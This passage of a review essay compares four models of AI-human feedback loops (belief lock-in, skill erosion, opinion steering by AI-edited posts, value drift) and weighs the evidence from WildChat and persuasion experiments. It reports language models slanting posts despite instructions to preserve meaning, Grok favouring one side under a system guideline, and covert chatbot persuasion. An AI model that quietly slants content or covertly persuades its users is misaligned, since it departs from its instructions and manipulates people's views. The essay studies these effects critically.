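*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models AI users trying to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every user observes the number with some random error and averages all their observations so far. They then combine this average with the AI's estimate, giving more weight to the more certain one. The AI forms its estimate by pooling the users' combined estimates.

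The users treat the AI as an independent source, but its estimate already contains their own evidence, so they count that evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

Suppose there are n users, the AI trusts each user's stated confidence to a degree τ₁, and each user trusts the AI's to a degree τ₂, where 1 means taking it at face value. Each round trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by nτ₁τ₂. The users end up with a false belief if

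nτ₁τ₂ > 1

Below this threshold, the recycled confidence fades and everyone converges on the truth. Above it, recycled confidence grows exponentially while confidence from new observations grows only steadily, so new evidence soon makes no difference. A group of 100 users crosses the threshold when both kinds of trust are slightly above 0.1.

"False" here only means "not exactly true". If nτ₁τ₂ is 1.1, the equations imply that an observation made 100 steps after the first counts less than 1% as much. The final belief is therefore roughly an average of the first few dozen rounds. With 100 users, those rounds contain thousands of observations, so their average would typically be off by only about 2% as much as a single observation. The locked-in belief would be badly wrong only if the early observations shared an error.

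The threshold also depends on how the AI pools its users. In the model, their confidence adds up, so a large crowd makes lock-in easy. Qiu and colleagues note, however, that people tend to place less trust in each member of a larger group. If the AI instead treated the whole crowd as one person, τ₁ would be 1/n and the condition for lock-in would become τ₂ > 1, meaning users would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

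The team also used a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and an authority that summarized their views. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, the agents converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, their average rose from about 0.5 to near 0.9. The Bayesian model has no pull towards extremes, so the two models agree that people converge but not on where they end up. The simulated people also received no new evidence, unlike those in the Bayesian model.

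### Handing over a share of one's thinking

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model skill instead of belief. Their three variables are human cognitive capacity H, the quality of the available data Q, and AI capability K. People hand over a share u of their thinking to AI. With some of the paper's constants combined, the equations are

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

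dQ/dt = cH − duK + r₂

dK/dt = eQ − fuK + r₃

People gain skill by thinking for themselves and lose it by relying on AI. Skilled people produce good data, which improves AI models, but AI-generated text lowers the quality of the data and of the models trained on it. The last term in each equation represents outside help, such as education, data curation or better model design.

Wu and colleagues report a critical level of reliance above which the healthy state becomes unstable and the system collapses. This does not follow from their equations, which have only one resting state for any fixed reliance u above zero, and that state is always stable. With a = b = 1 and no outside help, human capacity settles at (1 − u)/u, which falls steeply but without a tipping point, from 9 at u = 0.1 to 1 at u = 0.5 and 0.11 at u = 0.9. The team placed the threshold where the slope of the data-quality curve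 in its simulation changes most, but a smooth curve can have such a bend without anything becoming unstable.

A real tipping point could appear if reliance depended on skill. Suppose people hand over 20% of their thinking when H is above 2 and 80% when it is below. Those who start above 2 settle at 4, and those who start below it settle at 0.25.

One proposed remedy, improving AI models directly by raising r₃, also looks doubtful under the equations. It leaves the final K unchanged and lowers Q, because more capable models add synthetic text until the poorer data cancels out the improvement. Wu and colleagues describe their model as conceptual and unvalidated, and leave tests of its predictions to future work.

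### An AI that edits what people read

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) first had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. The models slanted the posts anyway. One of Google's Gemma models, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and gun control and less favourable to atheism. The team measured the slant with automatic classifiers and did not test how it affected readers.

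They then added this slant to the anchored rule:

xᵢ(t+1) = s Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t)) + (1 − s) xᵢ(0)

Here f(x) = mx + (1 − m)z is the opinion that readers see after the AI has edited a post. The AI pulls opinions towards z, and the pull is stronger when m is lower. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour who influences everyone and whose own opinion never changes.

If everyone is equally susceptible and people influence each other equally, the population's average opinion finally shifts by

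s / (1 − sm)

times the average slant of a single edit. Suppose the average opinion is 0.4, z is 0.8 and m is 0.9, so that editing moves the average post by 0.04. At s = 0.7, the population shifts by 0.076, and at s = 0.9 by 0.19. At s = 0.1, the susceptibility in the earlier example of one person and one AI, it shifts by only 0.004. The network therefore amplifies the slant only if people are fairly easy to influence, here with s above 0.53.

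In simulations on a real Twitter network with about 80,000 users, 60% of whom had AI edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the slant of a single edit. The slants were measured in the experiment, but the susceptibilities were assumed.

### The four models side by side

| Model | What changes | How AI influences people | Does the AI learn from people? | What keeps diversity alive | Outcome |
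| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Values | Pulls each user towards a picture of their past values | Yes, from its own user | Communities with different needs, and random changes | Slower adaptation |
| Qiu and colleagues | Beliefs about a fact | Repeats users' pooled beliefs, which they take for new evidence | Yes, from all users | Private observations, but only for a while | Agreement on a falsehood above the threshold, on the truth below it |
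| Wu and colleagues | Skill, data quality and AI capability | Does part of their thinking | Yes, through the data | Not in the equations | Less skill and worse data |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Opinions | Slants the posts they read | No | Attachment to first opinions | A shift in the average opinion |

Each outcome can occur without the others, though they sound related. In the DeepMind model, if conditions change at the same speed for two communities, assistants make both adapt more slowly but lose no diversity, because both lag equally and stay as far apart as before. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people who stay below the threshold lose their diversity because they all discover the truth.

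Opinion can also shift without becoming more uniform. Suppose two groups of equal size start at 0.2 and 0.6 under Tsirtsis and colleagues' rule, with s = 0.7 and everyone listening equally to everyone. They end at 0.34 and 0.46 without AI and at 0.42 and 0.54 with the AI from the example above, so the gap is 0.12 either way. If people give 90% of their attention to their own group, the AI narrows the gap, but only from 0.27 to 0.24.

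The idea of convergence on a falsehood is also hard to apply to values. The Bayesian model needs a correct answer that the observations provide evidence about, and people disagree about whether questions about values have one. Qiu and colleagues discuss harmful values as well as false beliefs, but their theorem covers only beliefs.

### Should an AI learn more from its users?

The models give conflicting answers to this practical question:

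| Model | If the AI learns more, or faster, from people |
| --- | --- |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Users adapt faster, provided they were already listening to the AI |
| Qiu and colleagues | Agreement on a falsehood becomes more likely |
| Wu and colleagues | Human skill and final AI capability stay the same, and data quality falls |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues, with learning added | The shift in opinion disappears |

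The last row follows from letting z move gradually towards the population's average opinion. The AI then ends up at that average and no longer pulls on it, so the average returns to where it would have been without AI. Similarly, *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single media source is significantly more powerful if it doesn't adapt its opinion to its audience.

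A closed loop, in which people and AI keep learning from each other, cannot be the common cause of these outcomes, because the AI in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model learns nothing from people. Its slant may even come from a single instruction. When the team tested the feature on X in which the chatbot Grok explains posts, Grok supported the stance of pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than that of pro-choice posts. Without a guideline telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

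Wu and colleagues describe a loop from human skill to data to AI and back to skill, but their equation for human skill, H, contains neither Q nor K. Unless reliance on AI changes with its capability, the model lacks the link from AI back to skill.

### The assumption that all four share

The models do share the weaker conclusion that greater reliance on AI eventually makes outcomes worse, as each team measures them. This agreement is less persuasive because the models also share the assumption that produces it.

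Attraction towards the AI is one candidate, but only three of the models include it, since Wu and colleagues' AI has no position to be attracted to. A lack of outside sources is not quite the answer either, because people in these models learn from changing conditions, make private observations, receive education or hold on to their first opinions.

The models leave out an AI that brings people useful knowledge they didn't already have. In them, the AI passes on information that is out of date, recycled or slanted, or its help makes people less skilled. The nearest exception is Qiu and colleagues' general equations, in which the AI makes one observation per step, like any user.

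Changing this assumption is the most likely way to make the models disagree. The analysis of the DeepMind model showed that an assistant shortens its user's lag if it speeds up learning enough. If Qiu and colleagues' AI relied only on its own measurements, τ₁ would be 0 and everyone would converge on the truth faster than they would alone. In Wu and colleagues' model, b would be 0 if using AI did not erode skill, and skill would keep growing at any u below 1. Tsirtsis and colleagues' AI would still shift opinion, but the shift would be an improvement if z were closer to the truth than the average opinion.

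Real AI systems sometimes do supply such knowledge. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, without instructions to persuade, reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. The effect clearly weakened only when the AI was forbidden to use evidence. But AI can spread falsehoods too, as Costello and colleagues found when they allowed chatbots to lie.

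The agreement between the four models therefore supports the claim that relying on AI does harm if the AI mostly returns old, recycled or slanted material. It is poor evidence that relying on AI does harm in general. Even the narrower claim covers several kinds of harm, each of which arises under its own conditions.

### Did chat users become less diverse?

Qiu and colleagues also checked for signs of lock-in using WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They extracted the concepts in the messages, arranged them in a tree by similarity and identified the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is high if two concepts picked at random from users' messages tend to be far apart in the tree.

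They predicted that diversity would fall over time. It did in conversations with GPT-4, but in conversations with GPT-3.5 the diversity of value-related concepts rose. They also predicted that the trend would turn downwards whenever the site switched to a new version of a model, because developers would have trained the new version on more recent human data. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches for which there was data.

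The team then analysed the most active 1% of users, controlling for each user's identity, language and other characteristics. All six measures of diversity fell with version updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

This is weak evidence for a feedback loop, because a new version differs from the old one in other ways besides having newer training data. Users may also ask a model different questions once it gets better at some tasks. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the new version with an equally capable one trained without the newer human data. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity fell, and call for randomized experiments. AI companies could run these on their own chatbots, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters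 a chatbot's replies.

The messages also show what people asked about rather than what they believed, and someone who stops asking about religion may be as religious as before. In the team's Bayesian model, people come to agree both above and below the threshold, so even a clear loss of diversity would not show whether users were converging on a falsehood or on the truth.

### How strong is the influence?

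The eight-week field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla helps estimate how much persuasion shifts attitudes, which modellers have mostly had to guess, though it provides no evidence about feedback loops. Covert argument moved attitudes to an economic policy by 0.034 standard deviations (the 1-point shift mentioned earlier), and one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 (the 21-point shift).

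To convert them into an influence strength, suppose that the chatbot's position was two standard deviations from the user's and that people update their opinions by repeated averaging. Covert argument then closed 1.7% of the distance in eight weeks, or about 0.2% a week, while the open conversation closed 18% at once. The table shows the results of putting these values into the DeepMind model's lag formula, with one step lasting a week and the other settings at their defaults.

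| Kind of influence | α per week | Lag, in weeks of drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 0 | 20 |
| Covert argument | 0.002 | 20.4 |
| The model's default | 0.1 | 40 |
| One open conversation every week, each as effective as the first | 0.18 | 56 |

With weekly steps, the default is much closer to constant open persuasion than to the covert chatbot's effect. It would match the covert chatbot's effect if a step lasted about a year, but then, with λ = 0.1, the assistant would correct only a tenth of its outdated picture each year.

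The distance of two standard deviations is a guess, and halving it would roughly double both estimates. The covert chatbot also argued only when the policy came up, whereas a personal assistant might influence its user during many daily tasks. A modeller could reasonably try values of α from about 0.002 to 0.2 per week, but should not treat the upper end as typical.

Other evidence also suggests that everyday influence is weaker than experiments imply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI models moved people's views on policy about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli discusses this result in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) and argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies. This absence would be weak evidence by itself, because few people have looked for it, but the eight-week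 experiment measured covert influence in ordinary use and found little.

The more likely reason for the gap between covert and open persuasion is that people in an assigned conversation hear many more arguments and facts on the topic, although the experiments on conspiracy theories cannot confirm this for economic policy. Openness probably doesn't cause the gap by making arguments more convincing, since telling participants in *Just the Facts* that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

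How reassuring weak influence is depends on the model. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a million users would reach the lock-in threshold even if both kinds of trust were only slightly above 0.001, because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If the AI instead treated all its users as a single source, trust that low would not cause lock-in.

Opinions about a policy also differ from values. Someone may change their mind about a minimum wage after learning how it affects employment and still care just as much about poverty. The 21-point shift may therefore overstate how far one conversation can change a person's values. But the 1-point shift doesn't show that values are safe from influence, because the covert chatbot argued about a policy and did not try to change what people care about. The study by Teng and colleagues is more relevant because it measured moral judgments, but its chatbot also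 argued for a particular view. To measure α as the DeepMind model defines it, researchers would have to give some people an assistant that keeps returning to their earlier values and compare them over months with people whose assistant does not.
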